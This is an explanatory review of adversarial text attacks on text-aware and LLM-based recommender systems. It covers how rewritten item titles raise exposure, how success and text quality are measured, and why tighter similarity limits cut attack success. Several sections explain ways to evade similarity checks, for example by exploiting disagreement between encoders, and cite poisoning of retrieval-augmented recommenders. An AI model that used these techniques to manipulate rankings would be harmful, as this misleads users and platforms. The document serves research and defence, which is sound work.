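# Attack Success Against Meaning and Fluency in Text Attacks on Recommender Systems

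## How text attacks on recommenders work and how they are measured

A recommender system selects a few products, films or news stories to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. For a long time, such systems learned mostly from what users bought, watched or clicked. A text-aware recommender also uses an item's title or description to select which users see it. This helps with new items, which have no purchase history, but it gives whoever writes the text some influence over who sees the item. In a text attack, someone changes the text of one item (the target item) so that the system recommends it more often.

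Nearly every attack in the literature has the second aim of making the new text pass for an ordinary listing. The two aims conflict to some degree, and much of the research examines how much. To follow that research, readers need to know how a system turns text into recommendations. They also need to check what each paper measures, because papers use the same words, such as "success" and "stealth", for different quantities.

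### From item text to a score

Text-aware recommenders begin by turning text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Li, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Text Is All You Need*, built one of the cleanest versions, a model called Recformer. It joins an item's attributes (title, brand, colour and so on) into one long "sentence" and encodes that sentence as a vector h(i). It encodes the user's history, a string of such sentences with the newest first, as a vector h(u). The score of item i for user u is the cosine of the angle between the two:

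score(u, i) = h(u) · h(i) / (‖h(u)‖ ‖h(i)‖)

The system scores every item in the catalogue, and the K items with the highest scores become the user's list. Recformer keeps no item IDs, so it scores items from their text alone.

Recent systems still use this design. *Leveraging Language Semantics for Collaborative Filtering with TextGCN and TextGCN-MLP* (2025) embeds titles alone and represents a user as the average of the items the user interacted with. *VLM4Rec* (2026) also averages item embeddings into a user profile and scores by cosine, and *EncodeRec* (2026) describes off-the-shelf language-model embeddings as widely adopted in recommendation. If all vectors are scaled to length one, an item's average score over all users is h(i) · m, where m is the mean of the user vectors. An attacker who wants a higher average must therefore turn the item's vector towards m. The words that do this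 may no longer describe the item, which creates the trade-off between attack success and meaning.

Other recommenders, such as TALLRec and CoLLM, are built on large language models. They put the titles from the user's history and the title of the candidate item into a prompt and ask whether the user would enjoy the candidate. The probability of a "yes" is the item's score. Many systems combine text with what they have learned from users' behaviour. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) expresses the general case as a function of a trained user embedding, a trained item embedding and an embedding of the item's text. An attacker gains less by editing the text when the function puts more weight on the trained user and item embeddings. Oh and colleagues give this as the likely reason why FDSA, which relies heavily on item IDs, was the least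 affected of the four systems they tested.

On most marketplaces, sellers write the text. The threat model in *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that merchants maintain titles and descriptions through interfaces that the platform provides. Sellers choose their own wording within the platform's rules. For example, Amazon's *New product title requirements effective January 21, 2025* cap most titles at 200 characters, ban a list of special characters unless they belong to the brand name, and restrict repeated words. News publishers have similar freedom over their headlines.

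### The attacker's problem

Write t for the original text, t′ for the changed text and f(u, t′) for the score that user u's recommender gives the target item once it carries t′. The attacker then faces a constrained maximisation:

choose t′ to maximise (1/|U|) Σ f(u, t′), summed over all users u in U,
subject to similarity(t, t′) ≥ τ, and t′ reading as natural text

The threshold τ is the value at which a constraint accepts or rejects a changed text. The objective varies between papers. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the average score, as above. Oh and colleagues' formal objective is stricter, requiring a higher score for every user. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) maximises the change in exposure under a cap on the distance between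 the old and new descriptions. In practice, the researchers tell a language model to change 10% of the tokens and then measure how much the meaning changed. A softer version drops the cap and combines promotion and text quality in one objective, with a penalty weight that controls the trade-off between them.

These text attacks happen after the recommender is trained. The older way to promote an item, the shilling attack, creates fake users whose ratings corrupt the recommender's training data. In the setting of Oh and colleagues, the model is frozen, and the attacker cannot change prices, images or anyone else's descriptions. The distinction between the two kinds of attack has since become slightly less clear. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) combines a rewritten title with fabricated interaction sequences, so its total effect is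 not the effect of text alone.

### Access, and the size of the change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recommender's parameters and gradients and can compute which direction in embedding space raises the score. Sellers do not have this access. Oh and colleagues present the white-box attack as a test a platform would run on its own recommender to estimate the worst case.

In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, but studies that use the term may still assume the attacker has a lot of access. Zhang and colleagues report between 39 and 142 queries per title for their attacks on Recformer with sports products. For each evaluation they averaged over a random tenth of the dataset's users, about 3,560 people. An ordinary seller cannot see how an item ranks for that many users, and the paper lists the difficulty of querying large live systems as a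 limitation. Oh and colleagues instead train a surrogate, a local copy that imitates the target system. They allow the attacker up to 5,000 fake profiles with at most 50 interactions each, and they assume the attacker knows which broad type of recommender is in use. For one of the two types, the attacker also receives predicted scores.

Attacks also differ in how much text they change. A small-edit attack changes a few characters or words. Zhang and colleagues tested two that work on characters (DeepWordBug introduces typos, PuncAttack inserts punctuation) and two that replace words (TextFooler and BertAttack). A rewriting attack replaces the whole title or description with newly generated text, as Oh and colleagues do with language models that they fine-tune or prompt. The distinction is less clear for a six-word title, where changing two words alters a third of the text, than for a hundred-word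 description.

### The four parts of an attack

Most small-edit attacks on recommenders adapt attacks on text classifiers and share a framework from that field. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library, splits every attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. This split made it possible to rebuild 16 published attacks from shared parts. The framework also suits recommenders because only the goal function has to change.

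One example in Zhang and colleagues' appendix is a toy titled "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park". Before any change, it appeared in the top 50 for 1.11% of users.

The goal function checks whether the attack has succeeded, which here means that exposure has risen by at least 0.05, or five percentage points. For a sentiment classifier, it would check whether the predicted label changed. The transformation proposes candidate texts. TextFooler's transformation replaces a word with a near neighbour from a table of word embeddings, so "People" might become "Inhabitants". Constraints then reject candidates that differ too much from the original. The new word must be close to the old one in embedding space and play the same grammatical role, and the whole title must stay above a minimum similarity to the original. How researchers choose those minimums matters a great deal, and a later section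 covers it. The search method determines which changes to try and in what order. TextFooler uses a greedy search that estimates which words matter most to the score, tries replacements for those words first and keeps the ones that help most.

For this title, the search ended at "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park", which raised exposure by 5.91 points to 7.02%, enough to count as a success. The new title met every constraint, but none of the constraints covers brand names. Little People is the name of a toy line, and any parent looking for it would find the new title odd.

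The constraints also determine how hard the search is. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the set of texts that the transformation can reach and the constraints allow, so a looser constraint adds candidates without improving the search method. Rewriting attacks fit this framework less neatly. Their transformation is a language model writing new text, and their constraint is often just a prompt instruction or a term in the training loss, with no check that rejects bad results. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make titles more attractive, the procedure did not use the recommender, so there was no search in the usual sense.

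### Measuring success

For a classifier, attack success is the share of inputs on which the attack makes the model fail. A recommender has no single wrong answer, so papers measure how far the target item has climbed. The most direct measure is exposure, the share of users whose top-K list contains the target item:

exposure(i) = (number of users with i in their top K) / (number of users)

Zhang and colleagues set K to 50. Yang and colleagues use nearly the same measure, which they call hit ratio, but count only users who have not yet interacted with the item.

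Oh and colleagues rely mainly on the average predicted rank, the target item's position in the full ranking, averaged over users (and over target items, if there are several). Lower is better. Their secondary measure, Appear@K, pools a whole set of target items and asks what share of all recommendation slots they fill:

Appear@K = (total number of target items in all users' top-K lists) / (K × number of users)

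They use K = 20. Appear@K is the mean exposure of the target items multiplied by the number of target items and divided by K, so values from papers that use different K or different numbers of targets are not directly comparable.

An attack that succeeds when measured by average rank can fail when measured by exposure. Suppose K = 50 and the target item ranks 900th, 700th, 60th and 40th for four users. Its average rank is 425, and its exposure is 0.25 because it appears in one of the four users' lists. If new text moves the item to 300th, 250th, 60th and 55th, its average rank improves to about 166, but its exposure falls to zero. An attacker who wants sales cares about exposure. Average rank is still useful to researchers because it shows movement far down the list, where exposure stays at zero.

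Percentage improvements in exposure can also mislead, because the starting exposure is so low. Each user's list has 50 slots and the sports catalogue in Zhang and colleagues' study holds 18,357 items, so the average item must appear in 50/18,357 of the lists, or about 0.27%. The study's "448% improvement" for TextFooler is a rise from 0.28% of users to 1.55%. That is a large gain for one seller, but more than 98% of users still never see the item in their lists.

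For recommenders where ranking a whole catalogue is impractical, Zhang and colleagues report purchasing propensity, the average predicted probability that a user will interact with the target item. This metric shows whether the item's score rose, but not whether the item overtook its competitors.

### Measuring text quality

Quality measures fall into two groups: those that compare the new text with the old, and those that look at the new text alone.

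Embedding cosine belongs to the first group. A language model embeds both texts, and the cosine between the two vectors is the semantic similarity. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. BERTScore matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other, using the cosine of their contextual embeddings. It then averages the best matches in each direction and combines the two averages into one score. Both measures are model estimates and can be wrong. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a second paper from the TextAttack group, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note that TextFooler's sentence encoder reached a correlation of 0.782 on a standard semantic similarity benchmark, compared with 0.865 for a BERT model trained for the task.

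ROUGE measures word overlap, not meaning. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. The title with "Inhabitants" keeps five of the six original words in order, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83, on both. BertAttack changed the original title to "Little joe Surprise Sounds Fun Park", which also scores 0.83, although "joe" has nothing to do with people in general. Counting changed words doesn't distinguish the two titles either, because each has one changed word.

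In the second group, perplexity is the most common measure. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each word a probability in the light of the words before it. For a text of n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a language model assigns the words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the text's perplexity is 64^(1/3) = 4. If the final word is rarer, with a probability of 1/512, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 16. One rare word has a larger effect in a short text because there are fewer other words to average it with. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but it is a less reliable sign for product titles, which are strings of nouns and brand names even before an attack. Zhang and colleagues found a mean perplexity of 2,159 for their unaltered sports titles and a slightly lower 2,071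 for TextFooler's versions.

Grammar errors are easier to interpret. A rule-based checker such as LanguageTool counts the errors before and after the change, and the difference is the number the attack introduced. This works better on sentences in a description than on titles, which are rarely full sentences.

### Three meanings of "stealth"

Papers call an attack stealthy for three different reasons, and often give them together. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) says in one sentence that adversarial texts resemble the originals, match the platform's style and barely affect overall recommendation performance. These properties are distinct and are measured in different ways.

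Cosine similarity, BERTScore, ROUGE and word counts measure how close the altered text is to the original. This closeness matters to a platform that stores earlier versions of a listing and can compare them, whereas a shopper sees only the current version.

Natural reading is judged from the new text alone. Morris and colleagues call it non-suspicion and test it by showing judges a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and asking which are which. They use a line of Shakespeare to show that a text can read naturally without staying close to the original meaning, and the reverse. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but looks tampered with because "gonna" is too modern for Shakespeare, while "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" reads well but changes the meaning. Of the three properties, natural reading is the nearest to detectability, the chance that a reader,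 a moderator or a program recognises the text as manipulated.

Unchanged recommendation accuracy is a property of the system. Researchers check how well the system still predicts what users go on to buy or how they rate items, using measures such as NDCG@10 (which rewards placing the right items near the top of a list of ten) or RMSE (the typical error in predicted ratings). Oh and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.76816 with their attack and 0.76821 without it. They expect so little change because the attack doesn't alter the model's parameters or the text of other items. Accuracy is a fair way to compare text attacks with shilling attacks, which do affect it. In Zhang and colleagues' toy data, 1,000 fake users lowered NDCG@10 from 0.0367 to 0.0340, a drop that an operator might notice.

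Stable accuracy is weak evidence about the text itself, because accuracy would hardly change if the target item's title were gibberish. Zhang and colleagues changed a tenth of the titles in the sports catalogue, yet NDCG@10 barely moved. It was 0.00780 with the original titles, 0.00782 after they added stock words of praise to the ends, and 0.00781 after BertAttack. The added praise doubled the mean perplexity, and BertAttack more than tripled it.

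## Why more promotion usually needs more change to the text

Suppose a researcher requires a changed title to have a similarity of at least 0.80 to the original, then raises the requirement to 0.90. Every title that passes at 0.90 also passed at 0.80, so the higher requirement can only remove options for the attacker. The best remaining title may promote the item as much as the best one did before, but not more.

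To put this generally, let A(τ) be the set of texts whose similarity to the original is at least τ, and let F(t′) be whatever the attacker wants to raise, such as the average score or exposure. The best attainable attack success at threshold τ is

S*(τ) = the maximum of F(t′) over all texts t′ in A(τ)

If τ₂ is higher than τ₁, then A(τ₂) lies inside A(τ₁), so S*(τ₂) ≤ S*(τ₁). The trade-off curve is S* plotted against τ. The original text has a similarity of 1 to itself and always meets the threshold, so the curve never drops below the item's starting success. This holds regardless of how the recommender works or how the researcher measures similarity.

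The same reasoning applies when an attack has several constraints. For beauty products, *PUDA*, the attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, requires the old and new titles to have an embedding cosine of at least 0.9 and a lexical similarity (shared words divided by all the distinct words in the two titles) of at least 0.7. Adding the second limit can only remove titles that passed the first.

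Fluency limits differ because sellers often write clumsy titles, so a rewrite can make an item both more fluent and more exposed. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite beauty titles, mean perplexity fell from 612 to 502 and exposure rose from 0.46% to 0.58%. The rewrites' mean cosine similarity to the originals was 0.82, so the text had still changed somewhat.

### The same problem with a penalty weight

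Many attacks replace the hard limit with a penalty. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, set out both versions for classifiers. For a recommender, the penalty version is:

choose t′ to maximise F(t′) − λ · d(t, t′)

Here d is the distance from the original text, such as 1 minus the similarity, and λ is the penalty weight. The attacker ignores text quality when λ = 0 and does best by leaving the text unchanged when λ is very high.

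Each value of λ selects the text with the highest penalised score, which gives one point on the trade-off curve. No other text can be at least as close to the original and have higher attack success, because its penalised score would then be higher. The selected text therefore has the highest attack success possible at its level of similarity. As λ rises, the selected text gets closer to the original or stays equally close, and its attack success falls or stays the same. Guo and colleagues varied the weight in attacks on news classifiers and saw this trade-off, which the next section covers.

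Varying the weight can miss parts of the curve, though. Suppose only three texts are available:

| Text | Similarity to original | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Light edit | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Heavier edit | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The light edit is the best choice under a threshold of 0.95. Under a penalty it is never the best choice, because the heavier edit has the highest penalised score when λ is below 2 and the original does when λ is above 2. A penalty sweep can therefore miss usable text that lies between the points it finds.

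When an attack has more than one penalty, raising one penalty's weight doesn't always lower attack success. In *TransFool*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) attacked translation models using one weight for similarity and another for fluency, and raising the fluency weight increased the attack's success rate. They explain that the stronger fluency term weakened the effect of the similarity term, so the new sentences strayed further from the originals. This is consistent with the formal argument, in which raising one weight guarantees only that the quality it controls doesn't get worse at the optimum. Attack success can still rise if the other quality falls.

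### A worked example with angles

In a hypothetical example, one user and one item are each represented by a vector of length one, and their score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, as in Recformer. The angle is 60 degrees, so the score is cos 60° = 0.50. We assume that the similarity check also uses the recommender's own encoder, and that the attacker can find a text whose vector points in any direction.

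If the new text must keep a cosine of at least t with the old one, it can turn by at most arccos t degrees. The attacker does best by turning it straight towards the user:

best score = cos(60° − arccos t), for t of 0.50 or more

| Minimum similarity t | Largest turn allowed | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.92 |

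The score rises fastest when the similarity limit is first loosened, because a cosine barely changes over small angles. Even a minimum similarity of 0.99 lets the text's vector turn eight degrees, which adds 0.12 to the score. At t = 0.50 the vector can point in the same direction as the user's, so loosening the limit further adds nothing.

Suppose an item needs a score of at least 0.80 to enter this user's list, which means an angle of about 37 degrees or less. The item at 60 degrees has to turn by 23 degrees, which lowers t to about 0.92. An item that starts at 45 degrees, with a score of 0.71, has to turn by only eight degrees, which lowers t to about 0.99. Items just below the cut-off therefore need little change, so testing an attack mostly on such items will understate how much change lower-scoring items need.

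The cut-off also affects the shape of the curve. For this user, tightening t from 0.80 to 0.92 doesn't change exposure, but tightening it slightly more drops exposure from 1 to 0. Each user has a different angle and cut-off, so these drops happen at different values of t, and over thousands of users they look like a smooth slope.

An item needs a lower score to enter a longer recommendation list, and the 2026 results in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* are consistent with this. The targets were the five least popular items in each dataset, and the recommender was retrained on the changed titles. On Goodreads, a dataset of books, none of the text attacks got a target into any user's top ten. In the top 50, the hit ratio rose from zero to between 0.02% and 0.07%.

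### Words come in steps

Replacing a word in a real title moves it to one of a finite number of points, so the attacker can't turn the text by an arbitrary angle, and even a simple constraint takes effect in sudden steps. The lexical similarity that PUDA uses shows this for the toy from the previous section, "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park". Replacing one word leaves five shared words out of seven distinct ones, a similarity of 0.71. Replacing two leaves four out of eight, or 0.50. If the attacker can only replace words, every threshold from 0.51 to 0.71 allows the same titles, but raising the threshold to 0.72 rules out every replacement.

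The best text is also hard to find because words are discrete, and gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly. Guo and colleagues instead optimise a table of probabilities, with one entry for each vocabulary item at each position in the text, and then draw texts from it. A good average result doesn't guarantee that a particular draw will fool the model, so they draw up to 100 times in their white-box tests.

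Sadrizadeh and colleagues instead move each word's vector in the direction that helps the attack, then replace it with the nearest word in the vocabulary. For most words, that is the original word. The procedure can also get stuck repeating the same sentences, so it accepts only sentences it has not produced before. Both methods find good texts, but neither guarantees that its text is the best one.

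### One text for many users

The worked example had a single user, but all users see the same title for an item. If their tastes differ, changing the text to suit some users makes it suit others less. If two users' vectors are 90 degrees apart, a text halfway between them scores 0.71 with each. A text aligned with one user's vector scores 1 with that user and 0 with the other, an average of 0.50. An attacker who maximises the average score will choose the halfway text. With a cut-off of 0.80, that text puts the item in neither user's list, while the text aligned with one user puts it in that user's list.

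Oh and colleagues' formal goal, a higher score for every user, can even be impossible to meet. Suppose an item's direction is already midway between those of two users, 30 degrees from each. This direction gives the highest possible total score for the pair, so any turn must lower the score for at least one of them. In practice, their training loss, which a later section explains, adds up shortfalls over a sample of users, so it can improve even if some users' scores fall.

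In their 2024 results on Amazon books, the targets' average rank and their share of top-20 slots sometimes moved in opposite directions. Against the recommender AMR, the strongest rewriting attack improved average rank from 549 to 497, but the top-20 share fell from 0.091 to 0.090. Against another recommender, HybridMF, text from an ordinary GPT-2 model worsened average rank from 543 to 651 but raised the top-20 share from 0.11 to 0.16. These figures pool about 100 target books, so part of the split could be between books rather than between users. Either way, average rank and top-20 share have different trade-off curves.

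### Comparing attacks is not tracing a curve

The argument concerns the best possible attack at each limit, but most papers report one average success and one average quality for each method. One method can beat another on both. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on beauty products, TextFooler reached an exposure of 2.84% with a mean cosine of 0.816, while DeepWordBug reached 2.13% and 0.806. TextFooler also led on both measures for sports products and toys.

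Guo and colleagues found the same with a classifier of Yelp reviews. BERT-Attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 5.1%, with a cosine similarity to the original texts of 0.77, while their own method cut it to 2.6% with a similarity of 0.83. This doesn't contradict the argument, because the weaker method was below the curve and had room to improve on both measures. A third method, BAE, kept the texts closer to the originals (0.90) but left accuracy at 12.0%. Neither BAE nor Guo and colleagues' method is better on both measures, as expected if there is a trade-off, but two points from different methods aren't enough to locate the curve.

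To trace a curve, researchers have to hold the method fixed and vary the limit. Sadrizadeh and colleagues saved computation by generating the sentences once and then counting how many successful ones remained above each similarity threshold. This count can only fall as the threshold rises, because a higher threshold only removes sentences. It is also a lower bound, since an attack that searched again at each threshold might find sentences that the single run missed.

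Even with a fixed method, measured success can rise when the limit tightens if the search is weak. Under a loose limit, a greedy search may choose a promising first replacement that uses up most of the permitted change and leaves no good second step. A tighter limit would have blocked that replacement and led the search to better ones. An attacker can avoid this by running the search under both limits and keeping the better result.

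The stated limit may not always hold either. PUDA retries until a title meets both thresholds or no attempts remain, then returns its best title, which may have failed the check.

More change doesn't guarantee more promotion. When Zhang and colleagues added words of praise to sports titles, the mean cosine fell to 0.90 and exposure fell from 0.28% to 0.24%. In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), a language model rewrote the descriptions of popular films to push them down the list of retrieved candidates. On average the films moved up instead, from 25.6th to 20.6th place with OpenAI's model and the heaviest rewrites. No search tested whether the wording meant to make a film look unpopular actually lowered its rank.

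### When two encoders disagree

The worked example assumed that the same encoder scores items and checks similarity. In practice these are often different models, and the attacker then wants a text that moves far in the recommender's embedding space but hardly at all in the checker's. If a text keeps a cosine of 0.95 in the checker's space but turns 40 degrees towards the user in the recommender's, its score is cos 20° = 0.94, well above the 0.75 in the table. Tightening the limit still can't help the attacker, because it can only remove texts from the allowed set, whichever encoder is used. But the threshold no longer determines how far the item can move in the recommender's space.

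Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured how much the choice of encoder matters. They ran two versions of their attack on an English-to-French translation model, one measuring word similarity with the translation model's own embeddings and the other with a separate language model's. They tuned the two versions to have similar success rates, 68.3% and 69.5%, where an attack succeeded if it more than halved BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference. They then used a third model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the new sentences with the originals. Mean similarity was 0.78 for the attack that used the translation model's embeddings and 0.85 for the one that used the language model's. Text that is close to the original in the attacked model's own embeddings can therefore be noticeably different from it when measured with another encoder.

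Changing the encoder can make an attack less successful. For a simpler attack that swaps words for their neighbours in embedding space, the same change raised similarity from 0.82 to 0.85 but lowered the success rate from 36.7% to 32.1%.

The same kind of rewrite can also have opposite effects on different recommenders. In the 2025 film study, rewrites meant to promote unpopular films combined emotional language with phrases borrowed from popular ones. They improved the films' average place among the retrieved candidates from 31.5 to 25.2 with OpenAI's model, but worsened it from 21.0 to 32.2 with Sentence Transformer. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

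A seller who doesn't know which encoder a platform uses takes this risk with every rewrite, although some rewrites still work on a different encoder. Oh and colleagues trained their attack using embeddings from the model that wrote the text, then tested it on recommenders that used another encoder, SBERT. The attack still improved average rank on all four systems when it used their stronger text generator and had full access to the recommender.

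## How constraint limits are set, and what happens when they are tightened

The most direct evidence for the trade-off comes from experiments that change the limit but keep the model, texts and search method the same. Most have tested classifiers and translation systems. In 2020, Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on attacks against a BERT classifier that labels movie reviews positive or negative. On 1,000 reviews, attack success fell from 91.1% to 10.6% with TextFooler's greedy search, and from 95.0% to 12.0% with a genetic search, which combines the best candidates so far into new ones.

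### Resetting TextFooler's limits with human ratings

Morris and colleagues had noticed that attacks with high success rates often changed what a text meant, so they asked judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, to compare original and changed texts. The judges saw the two versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each attack and dataset, ten judges rated each of 100 successful examples. The researchers had set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which introduced the genetic search, averaged 2.70.

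The researchers then reset TextFooler's limits in three steps. They first raised the word threshold, the minimum cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. This threshold was 0.5 in TextFooler and 0.75 in GeneticAttack. Judges rated whether swapping one word in a pair for the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers chose 0.9 based on these ratings.

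They then kept the word threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Judges rated 100 examples from each. They chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also replaced TextFooler's sentence encoder with a BERT model trained to measure similarity, so 0.98 isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's original sentence threshold. Finally, they used the grammar checker LanguageTool to reject any candidate that added a grammatical error.

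One review in their sample praised a film's "clever bits". Under the old limits, TextFooler changed this to "clever smithereens", and under the new ones to "clever traits". Both versions fooled the classifier. Most reviews had no such second option:

| Dataset | Success, old limits | Success, new limits | Meaning rating, old limits | Meaning rating, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
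| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Single-sentence movie reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (the same task, other texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The single-sentence reviews are the same dataset as in the opening figures, where the starting success rate was 91.1%. Morris and colleagues report both starting rates, and the difference between them is small compared with the drop in success after the constraints were tightened.

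The changes also became harder to spot. Judges told altered movie reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time under the old limits and 58.8% under the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Morris and colleagues had changed three limits at once, so they removed them one at a time to see which mattered most. On the single-sentence reviews, success rose from 10.6% to 11.6% without the grammar check, 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and 52.9% without the word threshold. On IMDB, removing the word threshold returned success to 87.1%, about its level before the limits were tightened. IMDB reviews are much longer, and one odd word probably changes a long review's embedding very little, so a sentence threshold alone restricts the attack less. It should restrict attacks more on a six-word product title.

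An earlier paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler's word threshold was also looser. When the experiment applied equal limits to both, the genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's greedy search, by 3.9 points with the old limits and 1.4 points with the new ones. The choice of limits affected success far more than the choice of search did. With the new limits, the genetic search used about 4,430 queries on average, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

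### Changing a penalty weight

Guo and colleagues used penalties instead of hard limits. Their method minimises the sum of three terms:

adversarial loss + λ_lm × (surprise of the text to a language model) + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore with the original)

The adversarial loss reaches zero once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. λ_lm is the fluency weight and λ_sim is the similarity weight.

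One study tested the similarity weight, λ_sim, at 10, 20 and 50 in attacks on classifiers of news articles. Each attack was optimised against GPT-2, then texts sampled from the result were tried on other classifiers until one worked. A higher weight kept the texts closer to the originals, but the attack needed more tries to reduce a classifier's accuracy to a given level. An attacker with a large query budget can therefore partly offset a stricter weight, though sellers on a real platform rarely have such a budget.

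Guo and colleagues compared attacks with and without the fluency penalty, keeping all other settings the same. In one example, the original article reported that the European Commission would approve accession talks with Turkey. Without the penalty, the attack produced non-words such as "Thecom" and "accessrage". With it, the text was mostly readable, but Barcelona had replaced Turkey. The penalty improved the wording but didn't preserve the facts. The comparison gives only examples, without success rates, so it doesn't show how much the penalty reduced attack success.

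The translation attack TransFool has the same three kinds of term. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested different settings on 1,000 English sentences for translation into French. Raising the similarity weight made the changed sentences more similar to the originals and lowered their perplexity, but it also lowered the attack's success. Larger optimisation steps made the sentences less similar and raised both perplexity and attack success. Stopping the attack after less damage to the translation kept the sentences closer to the originals, but fewer attacks succeeded.

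In another test, the researchers took the language model that TransFool uses for fluency and similarity and fine-tuned it on text like the sentences under attack. Fine-tuning worked like a tighter limit, lowering mean perplexity from 177 to 152 and the success rate from 69.5% to 61.1%.

### TransFool's threshold curves

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also plotted attack success against a minimum similarity, measured with the encoder that Morris and colleagues had recommended, and against a maximum number of added grammar errors. Because they filtered a single set of finished sentences, success could only fall as either limit tightened. TransFool succeeded more often than two older attacks, kNN and Seq2Sick, across the thresholds. The curves have no listed values, so the direction of the change and the order of the attacks are easier to read from them than the size of the drop.

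Their tables add some numbers. They list the mean similarity (from the Universal Sentence Encoder) for all sentences and again for the successful attacks alone:

| Attack | Success rate | Similarity, all sentences | Similarity, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| kNN | 36.5% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 0.75 | 0.56 |

For all three attacks, the successful sentences had changed more than the average sentence. The gap is largest for Seq2Sick, whose failed attempts must have averaged a similarity of about 0.82, raising the overall average above that of its successes. Averaging can similarly inflate the result of a recommender study if it includes every target item when only a few rose in the rankings.

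### Matching success first, then comparing the text

Two attacks at their default settings usually differ in both success rate and text quality. If one succeeds more often and the other produces better text, the comparison can't show whether either method is better, because each might match the other at a different threshold. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, avoided this problem by tuning every attack to about the same success rate and then comparing the texts.

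They attacked classifiers of short Yelp reviews and adjusted each method until the classifier's accuracy fell into one of three bands: 80–90%, 70–80% or 60–70%. One of the methods was their own "grey-box" attack, a text generator that needs the classifier during training but not afterwards. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and then the similarity to the original reviews, for a classifier that started at 96.8%:

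| Attack | Mild attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.5%, 0.89 | 73.6%, 0.84 | 62.2%, 0.83 |
| Grey-box | 87.7%, 0.84 | 77.1%, 0.75 | 66.5%, 0.67 |
| HotFlip | 80.3%, 0.48 | 75.3%, 0.38 | 62.5%, 0.36 |

Similarity, fluency scores and word overlap all fell with every step towards a stronger attack. The one exception was a fourth method, TYC, whose similarity was already below zero at the medium level and rose very slightly at the strong level. Xu and colleagues describe TYC's output as largely gibberish.

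The attacks in each band are only roughly matched on lost accuracy. In the mild band, HotFlip lowered accuracy by seven points more than the grey-box attack, which could explain part of its low similarity. That difference can't explain most of the gap, because TextFooler's strong setting lowered accuracy far more than HotFlip's mild one and still had a similarity of 0.83. TextFooler also had higher similarity than the grey-box attack in every band, while lowering accuracy slightly more. It had an advantage on similarity because its own constraint uses the same sentence encoder, but it also led on word overlap and fluency, and crowdworkers rated its texts the most natural and the closest to the originals.

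The design does not cover high success rates, because Xu and colleagues kept to lower ones so that human raters could make sense of the texts. Some attacks also can't reach a given band. For example, they could not get TextFooler to lower a second classifier's accuracy below 87.7%. For recommenders, the equivalent design would tune every attack to the same exposure, say 2% of users, and then compare the titles.

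### Does a better similarity encoder remove the trade-off?

Part of the fall that Morris and colleagues measured may come from the tools that enforce the limits. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, blame the encoder. Many encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it gives when "tasty" replaces "good". With this encoder, a similarity threshold high enough to exclude opposites also excludes acceptable synonyms.

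Their replacement averages the embeddings from seven small classifiers that they trained on labelled data, including sentiment and emotion datasets. It scores the "bad" sentence at 0.63 and the "tasty" one at 0.95.

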